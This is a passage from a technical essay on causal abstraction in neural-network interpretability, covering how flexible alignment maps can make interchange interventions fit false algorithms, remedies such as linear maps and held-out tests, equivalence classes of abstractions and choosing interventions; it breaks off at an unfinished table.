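3. A swap joins the source's first coordinate to the base's second. With 10 as the base and 11 as the source, the result is (4, 3), a code that no ordinary run produces. We are therefore free to choose which activations it converts back into. The algorithm has x1 = 1 from the base and D = False from the source, so it predicts True. We pick unused activations with a sum above 1.8, such as h1 = h2 = 1.
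4. Do the same for the other eleven mixed codes. In total, three of the twelve need a sum above 1.8 and nine need a lower one.

The IIA is now 1 over all sixteen pairs of base and source. We wrote the algorithm's predictions into the map and left the network unchanged.

No linear map can do this. Take 11 as the base, for which the sum is 1.88. The algorithm predicts False for the sources 01 and 10, so each of those swaps has to lower the sum by at least 0.08. Under a linear map, the change in the sum is linear in the difference between source and base, and the difference for 00 equals the differences for 01 and 10 added together. Swapping from 00 therefore lowers the sum by at least 0.16, and the network outputs False. But the algorithm predicts True, because the two inputs in 00 are the same.

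The general proof follows the same plan layer by layer. It covers interventions that copy values from other runs, including runs that already contain swaps in earlier layers. These runs produce only countably many activation vectors, but each possible output has a continuous region of activations that lead to it, so unused points always remain for the construction.

### The theorem's assumptions

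The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The first condition holds for text and for images of a fixed size, but strictly speaking it fails for the equality task, where Sutter and colleagues use vectors of real numbers as objects. Computers round those numbers, which makes the inputs finite but also limits the number of unused activations. The fourth condition is easy to meet if the network is much larger than the algorithm.

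The second assumption matters most to an auditor. The small equality network violates it by losing information, which is why we could rule out a copy of x1 in its left group. Layers with ReLU units or few neurons can lose information in the same way.

Transformers seem to lose less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. Their proof covers a layer's activations at all word positions together, and they only conjecture the same for a single position. Training could also change whether the assumption holds. For their trained equality networks, they checked 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same activations.

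The third assumption can fail in language models, whose activations usually have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. Some words may then never get the highest probability, whatever the activations are. Earlier research suggests this is rare in practice. The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, so the theorem doesn't explain the most striking experimental results.

### What flexible maps fit in practice

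Proving that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map, trained it by gradient descent, as in distributed alignment search, and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out interventions.

On the equality task, the identity map generally did worst. A non-linear map, a ten-layer reversible network, removed the third-layer drop in interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and gave nearly perfect IIA at every layer for "both equalities" and "left equality". With the most complex maps, "both equalities" also reached an IIA above 0.80 on the first layer of an untrained network, well above chance.

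"Identity of first argument" stayed near 0.50 under every map, although the collision check suggests that the layers still contain x1. The limiting factor was the search for a map. The reversible network reached an IIA above 0.99 on its training data when trained on 1,000 interventions, but no more than 0.55 when trained on 1.28 million. The network keeps x1, but in differences so small that the map can't easily separate them. In the first layer, the smallest distance between inputs that agree on both equalities was about 0.0006, compared with 0.011 for inputs that disagree on at least one.

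The language model experiments used the task about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect even before training, at every size. It was somewhat worse for the two small models after training, possibly because their activations end up concentrated in a few directions.

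A model that can't do the task can still have a perfect IIA. When base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so the model gives its own output and no map can correct it. The perfect scores must therefore come almost entirely from pairs in which base and source differ, where the map can steer the output. An auditor can catch this by also checking ordinary accuracy, but that check doesn't help detect a false algorithm attributed to a network that does solve the task.

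Sutter and colleagues also tested that case, using networks whose algorithm they knew. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns True if either check passes. The other, And-Or, checks the middle pair separately from the outer two. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the inner variables of And-Or-And in its second layer and another to hold those of And-Or, then tried to align both algorithms with each network. The scores are for the second layer, from the best of ten runs.

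| Algorithm built into the network | Maps | IIA of that algorithm | IIA of the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | Non-linear | near 1.00 | near 1.00 |
| And-Or | Linear | about 1.00 | about 0.65 |
| And-Or | Non-linear | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |

This is the most worrying result for auditors, because the flexible maps erased a real distinction. It's a weaker argument for linear maps, because training had placed each variable in fixed neurons, so the linear family was certain to contain the right alignment. This isn't guaranteed in an ordinary network.

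### The class depends on the family of maps

We can now state exactly how the maps affect the equivalence class. Fix the inputs and the permitted kinds of swap, and let Φ be a family of alignment maps. Write C(Φ) for the set of candidates, each an algorithm with a map from Φ, whose predictions all come true. Then

$$\Phi\subseteq\Phi' \;\Rightarrow\; C(\Phi)\subseteq C(\Phi')$$

Adding maps to Φ can enlarge the class but never shrink it. If Φ contains every invertible map and the theorem's assumptions hold, every algorithm for the task that fits into the network appears in C(Φ). Behavioural testing alone would leave the auditor with the same list of algorithms, so the swaps rule none of them out. If the auditor fixes the map in advance, a single failed swap still refutes an algorithm under that map, but the same algorithm will pass under a different one.

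The extra candidates may be compatible with each other. In the AND network, the algorithm that copies x1 and the one that computes D are mapped to different sets of activations, and each correctly predicts the effects of its own swaps. More swaps on the same four inputs would not refute either one.

A report that three algorithms survived is therefore incomplete unless it includes the family of maps, the layers searched, the number of dimensions per variable and the training procedure. The procedure matters because gradient descent may be able to find only a small part of the stated family, as the result for the first argument shows.

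### Restricting maps to linear ones

The most common way to avoid the problem is to allow only linear maps. Researchers usually justify this by arguing that layers typically begin by taking weighted sums, so the next part of a network can easily read linearly available information. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list many variables that researchers have located in language models with linear methods, in tasks such as arithmetic, sentiment analysis and factual recall. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

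The evidence for linearity is weaker than it looks, because the cited studies assumed it from the start and could hardly have found anything else. There are also counterexamples in smaller networks. Some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol as a direction and its position as the order of magnitude along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no linear subspace separates them.

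An auditor who used linear maps would have rejected the alignment with the untrained version of the largest Pythia model. The maps' IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training and came close to 1 only at the end. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even a linear map may learn some of the task itself.

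### Requiring success on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it treats every activation vector individually. It's natural to require that an alignment also work on inputs that weren't used to find it. This kind of generalization is the main point of the explanations that interest Geiger and colleagues. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces has really learned the equality algorithm, the child should also be able to compare arrows. They cite a 2025 result by Huang and colleagues that variables located with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

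In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still reached perfect IIA, and linear maps reached reasonably high IIA. Using different names therefore distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one even when non-linear maps are allowed.

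The same requirement does not rule out spurious maps in the equality task or the task with three pairs. The objects in both are random vectors, so nearly every object in the test data was already new, yet flexible maps exceeded 0.80 on an untrained network and fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly on trained ones. Reporting that a map works on new inputs is therefore of little use unless the auditor says how those inputs differ from the old ones. New draws from the same distribution may be too easy a test, and a change of format or wording is likely to be a harder one for a spurious map to pass.

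### Penalising complexity

Another option is to prefer alignments that need simpler maps. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. A four-layer map did almost as well, with a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training advanced, and the model began to succeed at the task around step 3,000. The algorithm became easier to find as the model learned the task, which the eight-layer map's IIA alone would not have shown.

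A limit of two layers would have counted against the untrained model in this experiment, but nobody has a principled reason to choose two over four. Researchers have debated the same issue for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues consider the question unresolved.

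As a safeguard, auditors can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. If a map reaches 0.80 on the untrained copy, then 0.85 on the trained network is weak evidence, even if it is well above chance. This control only measures how much the map can achieve without a trained network, so it can't be used to determine which of two algorithms the trained network uses.

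### Tying maps to what the network uses

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a new version of an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under simple definitions of running a computation, almost any physical system runs almost any computation. An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a very simple map can cause this problem.

A circuit for the equality task could have two inner units. The first computes whether x1 = x2, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use the result. The second computes the whole answer directly from the four objects, and the output copies it. We can recode the second unit as a new variable that records whether the two original units are equal. Since the answer is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), the new variable always holds the truth value of x3 = x4 in ordinary runs. In the new coordinates, the circuit runs "both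 equalities".

For the base (1, 1, 3, 2), the units are True and False, and the recoded pair is also True and False. The source (2, 1, 3, 3) has False in its first unit. Swapping that value into the recoded pair gives False and False, which converts back to False and True in the units. The output becomes True, as "Both equalities" predicts. But converting back changed the unit that holds the answer, so the two equalities were compared during the intervention rather than inside the circuit.

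Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use the map to control the output reliably, but they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. To predict new cases, they argue, an explanation should place the algorithm's variables in parts that are native to how the system works. An auditor who follows this advice would check whether later computation uses the values that the map picks out. The circuit fails this test because nothing uses its first unit. The untrained Pythia models should fail too, since random weights would make systematic use of the giver's position only by coincidence.

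This idea comes closest to explaining what is wrong with the spurious alignments, but it can't yet be used as a test. Geiger and colleagues give no formula for "native" and expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. A successful swap isn't enough evidence by itself, because it may work by activating pathways that are unused in ordinary runs. For now, it is more practical to require that the map be linear and that the alignment hold on new inputs, and an auditor can require both.

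### Testing the metrics on known systems

IIA may also fail to detect a wrong abstraction even when the map is simple. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey simulation, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. They built the correct map for each system by hand and then broke the explanation in various ways. Only metrics based on interventions reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones.

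IIA did well overall but detected only two of six faults designed to be hard to see. It compares only outputs, so it can miss errors in the inner variables, and it doesn't check that the parts left out of the explanation are irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues propose the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) instead. In the version that starts from the high-level model H, the experimenter draws a random intervention ν on H and then a random matching intervention μ on the low-level system L. The error is the average difference between the resulting values of the chosen variables Y:

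$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu,\mu}\big[D\big(H_{\nu}(Y),\ \tau(L_{\mu}(Y))\big)\big]$$

Here τ is the translation into high-level values, as before, and D measures the distance between two values. Some interventions also add noise to low-level variables that the map leaves out, which should make no difference if those variables are irrelevant. CAE detected all six faults with the noise and four without it.

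For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation almost every time. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the error is. If a wrong explanation fails on a share p of inputs, the number grows in proportion to 1/p, and experiments with compiled transformers of different sizes confirmed this.

The noise test is stricter than the definition of abstraction. It would penalise "left equality" in the small equality network for leaving out the units for the second pair, even though that explanation is true.

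CAE doesn't solve the problem of flexible maps either, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. It scores a map that has already been chosen, and all the maps in their benchmark were simple and built by hand. The spurious map for the AND network would still pass if we added a second inner variable, a copy of x1, to the strange algorithm and assigned it to the second coordinate. The map would then leave nothing out for the noise to disturb, and every combination of the two coordinates would still give the predicted output. The auditor therefore has to fix the family of maps before computing the score, whichever metric they use.

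## Which results about equivalent graphs carry over to abstractions

The theory of Markov equivalence gives analysts a test for equivalence, a drawing of the whole class, an algorithm that counts its members, and rules for what an experiment will settle. An argument for giving auditors the same tools needs five premises:

1. The evidence leaves a definite set of candidate abstractions.
2. A quick check decides whether two candidates are equivalent.
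3. The class has a compact summary, like the essential graph.
4. Someone can count the class or sample from it fairly, as Clique-Picking does for graphs.
5. New interventions split classes and never merge them.

Two results carry over to abstractions almost unchanged. The candidates form a definite set, and interventions can narrow it. The quick check fails in general, and the summary and the count are available only when all candidates share the same variables and alignment map.

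### A definite set of candidates

Once an auditor fixes the inputs, the interventions and the family of alignment maps, each candidate abstraction either predicts every observed result or gets at least one wrong. The set of candidates that predict every result is therefore well defined, but Sutter and colleagues showed that it can include every algorithm for the task if the maps are unrestricted.

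A statistician infers independences from a limited sample and may get them wrong, whereas an auditor who repeats a swap in a network gets the same result every time. But the auditor's list of candidates is less trustworthy. Three variables allow only 25 DAGs, one of which is right if there are no hidden common causes or cycles, while nobody can list every algorithm that a network might run. The guarantees that Khanzadeh and colleagues prove all assume that the true system is among the candidates. An empty version space shows that this assumption is false, but the assumption can also be false when the version space is not empty.

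### The same graph with different predictions

A small example shows why Verma and Pearl's criterion doesn't work for abstractions. A network computes the AND of two bits, x1 and x2, and the auditor knows that its output is 1 exactly when x1 is 1 and the later layers treat the inner unit h as 1. The activation of h is different for each of the four inputs, so observing it doesn't reveal which activations count as 1. When x1 is 1, h has to match x2, or the output would be wrong. When x1 is 0, the output is 0 whatever h is. This leaves four candidates for what h stands for:

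| Input (x1, x2) | Both are 1 | Copy of x2 | Inputs are equal | x1 is 0 or x2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All except "copy of x2" have the same graph, in which x1 and x2 point to h, and x1 and h point to the output. They therefore have the same adjacencies and colliders, but they make different predictions. If we transplant h from the source 01 into the base 10, the output becomes 1 under "x1 is 0 or x2 is 1" and stays 0 under "both are 1" and "inputs are equal".

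Verma and Pearl's criterion works for DAGs because a DAG represents every set of mechanisms that fits its arrows. An abstraction instead has one particular function for each variable, and its arrows show only what that function depends on.

No known criterion for abstractions is as simple as "same adjacencies, same unshielded colliders", though some results cover part of the problem. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) worked out which high-level graphs are possible for a given low-level graph. They are the DAGs we can reach by repeatedly merging variables or marginalising out a variable that points to at most one other variable. This result restricts the arrows in the high-level graph but not the functions relating its variables.

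*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* covers relabelling. If two alignment maps use the same groups of neurons and always agree on which activations of a group share a value, their abstractions differ only in the names of those values. Sun and Toneva give conditions for equivalence in terms of similar activations, but the gap between their bounds is wide for any short explanation.

Otherwise the auditor has to compare predictions directly. For candidates with the same variables, Khanzadeh and colleagues show that two are equivalent if their mechanisms agree in every state that a permitted intervention can produce. Candidates whose mechanisms disagree in such a state can still be equivalent, because later variables may hide the disagreement, as x1 = 0 does in the example. Deciding whether any intervention up to a given cost separates two candidates is NP-complete, even if every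 variable is binary and has at most two parents, so no known method is always efficient. But if the auditor changes only a few variables at a time, a computer can check every option in polynomial time.

### Summarising and counting the class

The class in the AND example can be summarised compactly by a truth table for h with blanks at 00 and 01. Each blank can be 0 or 1, so the class has 2² = 4 members. Khanzadeh and colleagues generalise this to candidates that share their variables and possible parents. Without noise, each observed combination of parent values fills in one entry of a mechanism's table. If m entries stay blank, the class has 2^m members.

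This simple count may no longer hold after the first intervention, because one result can depend on several blanks. For example, a result might show that two entries differ without showing which is 1. Khanzadeh and colleagues store such results as linear inequalities and use integer programming to check whether any remaining members disagree. The inequalities describe the class exactly but, unlike an essential graph, don't let a person read off what its members have in common. Counting the solutions of such constraints is also #P-complete in general.

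Suppose an auditor draws candidates uniformly from the class, picks a swap on which they disagree, and discards those it refutes. The rest are generally no longer a uniform sample of the class, because the auditor chose the swap based on that sample. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore draw a fresh sample whenever they estimate how much the remaining candidates disagree.

These results don't cover candidates with different variables or maps. Before counting those, the auditor has to decide which differences to ignore, such as different matrices for the same subspace. Results are scarce even for causal graphs more general than DAGs. Jahn and colleagues note that equivalence is much harder to characterise for these graphs and that little is known about the sizes of their equivalence classes.

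### How interventions refine the class

In the AND example, transplanting h from 00 into the base 10 fills in one blank, and transplanting it from 01 fills in the other. Each swap halves the class. Khanzadeh and colleagues describe this kind of refinement with a separation cost k, the cost of the cheapest intervention on which two candidates disagree. Any three candidates satisfy

$$k(P,P'')\;\ge\;\min\{k(P,P'),\,k(P',P'')\}$$

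If P agrees with P′ on everything within a budget, and P′ agrees with P″ within the same budget, then P also agrees with P″. The candidates therefore form equivalence classes at every budget, and a larger budget can split these classes but cannot merge them.

Interventional Markov classes behave in the same way, but an analyst can tell from an essential graph which undirected edges an experiment will orient, whatever the mechanisms are. An auditor of abstractions has to work out what each candidate abstraction predicts for each intervention, which takes little computation for a few small high-level models but a lot for a large class.

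### Why independences are a poor guide inside a network

Ordinary graph-discovery algorithms assume faithfulness, which deterministic relations violate. An auditor therefore may not be able to avoid these difficulties by running such an algorithm on recorded activations.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a simple example. In the chain X→Y→Z, let Y be an exact function of X. X and Z are independent given Y, as in any chain, but Y and Z are also independent given X, because X determines Y. The PC algorithm, a standard method, removes the line between two variables whenever it finds a set of variables given which the two are independent. Here it removes the lines from Z to both X and Y, which leaves Z unconnected even though X and Y both influence it.

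Every activation in a network is an exact function of the input. Once we know the input, knowing one layer adds no information about the next, so an algorithm that infers links from independence tests would remove the link between them. D-separation, with a capital D, accounts for the extra independences that deterministic relations create. But if two variables X and Y determine each other, they carry the same information, and no independence test can show which of them acts on a third variable Z. Layers that preserve all the information about their inputs have this problem.

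Grouping variables can avoid some violations of faithfulness. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that deterministic or exclusive-or relations within a group can violate faithfulness there without violating it between groups. Grouping doesn't help with successive layers, because the deterministic relation is between the groups.

Adding independent noise to every activation would break the exact relations and bring the network closer to meeting the theory's assumptions. But the analysis would then recover the connections between neurons, which the auditor already knows.

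### Unknown variables and several true levels

In graph discovery, the analyst is given the variables and looks for the arrows, whereas an auditor knows the arrows between neurons and has to find the high-level variables. This affects what the size of a class means. Two different DAGs over the same variables can't both be the true causal graph, so a large Markov class means the analyst knows little. A large class of abstractions may just contain one mechanism at many levels of detail, because, as Englberger and Dhami prove, an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original model. If eight of ten surviving abstractions contain a certain variable, this may only mean that the search returned eight versions of one description.

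Not every coarser description is true. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses the abstract invariance condition, which allows two values to be merged only if they have the same downstream effects. In the paper's example, insurance claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. If an analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap", the effect of choosing a cheap plan is ambiguous because it depends on which of the two is chosen.

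Merging the plans also means that the coarse model needs an extra arrow, from the insurer to the outcome. In the detailed model, the insurer affects claims only through the plan. But 80% of the cheap plans that the first insurer sells are plan 1, compared with 20% for the second insurer. A customer with a cheap plan therefore has a success probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 with the first insurer and 0.26 with the second.

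Xia and Bareinboim's solution is to treat an intervention on "cheap" as a random choice among the plans it covers. This gives lossy abstractions a clear meaning, but it makes the high-level model probabilistic, so its predictions depend on how often each plan is chosen. An auditor can often avoid the problem by swapping these plans for one another and checking that the output never changes.

### Graphs whose nodes are clusters

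Work on cluster graphs comes closest to a graphical criterion for coarse descriptions. The analyst sorts the variables into clusters and draws an arrow from one cluster to another if any variable in the first is a parent of any variable in the second. The partition is admissible if the resulting graph has no directed cycles.

*Causal Discovery over Clusters of Variables in Markovian Systems* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) showed that colliders no longer identify the equivalence class. For example, the middle cluster Z may contain two variables, Z1 and Z2, with no connection between them.

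| Arrows between variables | Cluster graph | X and Y independent? | Independent given Z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Z1←Y | X→Z←Y | yes | no |
| X→Z1 and Y→Z2 | X→Z←Y | yes | yes |
| X→Z1→Y | X→Z→Y | no | yes |
| X→Z1 and Z2→Y | X→Z→Y | yes | yes |

A cluster collider and a cluster chain can imply the same independences, while two cluster colliders can imply different independences. If the analyst treats clusters as ordinary variables, the PC algorithm wrongly orients the chain in the last row as a collider.

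Anand and colleagues therefore add three kinds of annotation to the graph. An independence arc records whether the outer two of three neighbouring clusters are connected only before conditioning on the middle one, only after, or never. A separation mark identifies a longer path that looks open at every step but matches no open path between variables. A connection mark identifies another cluster that opens a path when we condition on it, because it contains an effect of a collider inside the middle cluster. They prove that two annotated graphs with the same partition of the same variables imply the same separations between clusters if and only if they have the same adjacencies and annotations.

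This is a true counterpart of Verma and Pearl's theorem, but it requires annotations that record independences directly, whereas their theorem needs only the arrows.

To learn a class from data using the theorem, an auditor would have to assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and an admissible partition chosen in advance. The partition is the hardest part for biologists. Samad, Zhang and Ribeiro (2026), in *GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks*, point out that checking admissibility requires the graph that the analyst is trying to learn. When they grouped E. coli genes by shared biological process, 18.1% of the partitions were inadmissible, compared with 65.3% to 82.3% for other methods based on similarity of function.

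An auditor can check admissibility because the network's graph is known. If every cluster stays within one layer, no cycle can arise. A cluster with neurons in layers 1 and 3 can form a cycle with a cluster in layer 2. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) extends the theory to allow such cycles. But the auditor still has to know which neurons belong together, which is a large part of what an abstraction is supposed to reveal.

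The assumption about hidden causes is also doubtful, since neurons that an abstraction leaves out may influence several of its variables. A 2026 extension by Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, *Causal Discovery over Clusters of Variables in Non-Markovian Systems*, allows hidden common causes. They find that observational data can't determine the direction of any arrow if every cluster contains more than one variable. This matters less to auditors, who already know the order of the layers, but it shows how little can be learned from the independences between groups.

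*Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) explains that many detailed graphs fit one cluster graph, so the cluster graph stands for a class of possible detailed graphs. An auditor faces the opposite ambiguity, with one detailed graph and many possible coarse descriptions of it.

### Recovering concepts from activations

Causal representation learning addresses the problem of unknown variables. Researchers assume that meaningful latent variables c, such as a text's sentiment and topic, produce the observed data through an unknown function, and they look for conditions under which a method must recover those variables. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability research needs guarantees of this kind.

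Without further assumptions, recovery is impossible. If an encoder and decoder reconstruct the data well, we can scramble the encoder's output in any invertible way and have the decoder unscramble it first. The reconstruction is equally good, but the coordinates now mean something else.

One solution is to use pairs of samples that differ in some of the concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe a result for sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from such pairs. Under the method's assumptions, including sufficiently diverse changes, the recovered variables are

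$$\hat c = P\,D\,c$$

for the concepts that vary, where D rescales each concept and P changes their order. With two concepts, the method might return (−3c2, 0.5c1). An auditor can still change one concept without touching the other, which would not be possible with (c1 + c2, c1 − c2). But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them.

An auditor who uses this result must assume that the concepts of interest produced the activations and that these concepts vary in enough different combinations across the data. Even then, recovering a concept doesn't prove that the network uses it. In the equality task, the four objects vary freely, so a method of this kind might recover them. But the algorithm's variable is whether two of them match, which is a function of the objects and not a separate source of variation.

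A concept may also occupy a block of several coordinates, and some methods recover each block only up to an invertible recoding within it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026) determines when an abstraction survives such a change. Fix a low-level model and a division of its variables into blocks, one per concept. Let T be any one-to-one recoding of the model's states, and let σ be a reordering that moves each coordinate to a place with the same range of values. Every constructive abstraction on those blocks stays constructive on the reordered blocks if and only if

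$$T=\sigma\circ D$$

where D recodes each block separately.

A recoding that mixes blocks can preserve a particular abstraction, but it always breaks at least one other. For example, let x1 and x2 be bits in separate blocks, and replace them with y1 = x1 + x2 (mod 2) and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1, which is no longer a simple intervention that sets a variable to a constant. Recovering x1 also requires both y1 and y2.

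By the theorem, recodings within a block do not create new explanations, so an auditor can ignore them when counting. The theorem doesn't help the auditor find the blocks, because it assumes that the auditor already has them and an exact abstraction to go with them. It also covers only interventions on whole blocks.

The paper includes a small test with autoencoders trained separately on synthetic data. Four of ten additional models reconstructed the data well enough to be used. The researchers edited a concept in a reference model and translated the edit into these four, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The result is encouraging but weak evidence for real networks, because the models' architecture matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to locate the concepts.

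The same paper describes work by Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) that comes closer to identifying the abstraction itself. They compare observations from before and after unknown interventions to find which latent variables can't be distinguished, and represent each such group as one higher-level variable. The interventions then determine the level of detail, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it. An auditor could apply the same rule by merging two proposed variables whenever no permitted swap can change one without changing the other.

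## Which interventions separate rival abstractions

An auditor who can run any intervention still has to choose which ones to run, because some add no information, like two of the five swaps in the parity audit. Statisticians face the same choice with causal graphs. A single experiment there may be a clinical trial, so they have worked out how many experiments an analyst needs and which variables to set.

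### Choosing experiments for a causal graph

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) considers an analyst who has no data on N variables and wants to find every arrow between them. Each experiment sets some variables to random values, which cuts the arrows into them. If an experiment sets neither variable in a pair, the analyst learns whether an arrow joins them. If it sets one, the analyst learns whether that one points to the other, but can't tell an arrow in the opposite direction from no arrow. If it sets both, the analyst learns nothing about the pair. In the worst case, each pair therefore needs one experiment that sets exactly one of the variables and another that sets neither or only the other one.

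An analyst who can set only one variable at a time needs at most N − 1 experiments if N is greater than 2, and some graphs need that many. With no limit on the number of variables per experiment, the worst case falls to ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1. With a limit of k variables, where k is less than N/2, it is

$$\Big(\frac{N}{k}-1\Big)+\frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k$$

For eight variables, these bounds are seven experiments when setting one variable at a time, five when setting two, and four with no limit. The analyst can do it in four by numbering the variables from 000 to 111 in binary and having each of three experiments set the variables that have a 1 in a particular digit. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so at least one experiment sets exactly one of the pair. But all three experiments set variable 111, so the analyst can't yet tell an arrow into it from no arrow. A fourth experiment that sets no variables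 lets the analyst tell these apart.

The bounds assume no hidden common causes, feedback or selection bias, and no prior knowledge of the graph. They also assume that the data show exactly the independences the graph implies, which in practice requires faithfulness and unlimited data.

An analyst who already has the correct essential graph needs fewer experiments. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) proves that ⌈log₂ ω⌉ are then enough, and in the worst case necessary, where ω is the size of the largest clique of undirected lines. The method colours the variables so that neighbours differ, then sets all variables of half the colours at once. In the four-variable component with ten members, the largest clique has three variables, so two experiments identify any member. Setting variable 2 in one experiment and variable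 3 in the other works, because every line joins a set variable to an unset one in at least one of them.

Their other strategy sets one variable at a time, picking the one that leaves the fewest undirected lines in the worst case. Because it looks only one step ahead, it needs three interventions in one of their examples when two would be enough. They compared both strategies with random choices on 4,000 simulated models with 10 to 40 variables. With unlimited data, both strategies needed fewer experiments than purely random targets, but picking the variable with the most neighbours did about as well as the one-variable strategy. With 50 samples per experiment, random targets did just as well in graphs with 30 variables, because estimation errors mattered more than the choice of target.

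Checking a graph is often much easier than finding it. Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, assume that the analyst knows the essential graph, has unlimited data and can use hard interventions. To confirm a proposed member of the equivalence class, the analyst only has to test each arrow whose reversal alone would keep the graph in the class. If each intervention targets a single variable, the analyst needs to intervene only on the smallest set of variables that includes an endpoint of every such arrow.

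For example, a class can be drawn as 1,023 variables in a row, joined by undirected lines. Each member of the class has one source, and all arrows point away from it. If an analyst proposes a source, one intervention on it confirms or refutes the proposal. An analyst with no proposal can intervene on the middle variable, see which side the source is on, and repeat this in the remaining half, which takes at most nine interventions. An analyst who has to choose every intervention in advance needs 511. Choo and colleagues prove that for n variables, finding the true member takes at most on the order of log n times as many interventions as checking a proposed one.

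This is encouraging for an auditor who receives an explanation from a developer, because that auditor is also checking a proposal. But the bounds don't carry over to abstractions, because they count edges between known variables. Joint interventions can even have the opposite effect. Setting the variables at both ends of an arrow hides the arrow, but when a network holds several copies of a value, an auditor may need to change more than one copy at once to see what they do.

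### Edited inputs, ablations and single swaps

The simplest intervention is to edit the input. This separates explanations that rely on different features, as long as the edit breaks the correlation between those features. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 examples in which the colour of handwritten digits tracked their size. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the classifiers' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time. Colour-based labels differed from shape-based labels equally often, so the classifiers had apparently learned to read the colour. If two explanations give the same answer for every input, separating them requires intervening inside the network.

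Ablation replaces the activations of one part of a network with a fixed value, usually zero or their average, to test whether the network depends on that part. In the small equality network, setting the left units u₁ and u₂ to zero has the same effect as making the first pair match. The answer changes on the 54 of 81 inputs where that pair doesn't match, and accuracy falls from 100% to 33%. Setting the right units to zero also reduces accuracy to 33%, so an auditor can't tell from accuracy alone which units carry which equality, but could tell from a list of the inputs on which the answer changed.

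The result also depends on the value at which the units are fixed. The average activation of each left unit is 4/9, and setting both units to this value has the same effect as an unequal pair. The answer then changes on the other 27 inputs, and accuracy falls only to 67%. The two scores differ although the mechanism is the same, so neither reliably measures how important the units are.

With an interchange intervention, the auditor can choose a source input for which the rival abstractions predict different outputs. Swapping one variable this way separates explanations that disagree about what a part of the network contains, but it may show nothing if several parts contain the same information.

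### Redundancy and joint swaps

Suppose a network receives a number from 1 to 9 and accepts it if it is between 4 and 6. An auditor has three explanations of five inner units:

- **Five copies:** every unit records whether the number is between 4 and 6, and the network accepts if at least four units are on.
- **Half-checks:** units 1 and 2 record whether the number is at least 4, units 3 and 4 whether it is at most 6, and unit 5 whether both are true. The network again accepts if at least four are on.
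- **Bystanders:** the units have no effect on the answer, which reaches the output by another route.

Assume that each unit has a different activation for every number, so that reading it doesn't show what later layers use.

| Swap | Five copies | Half-checks | Bystanders |
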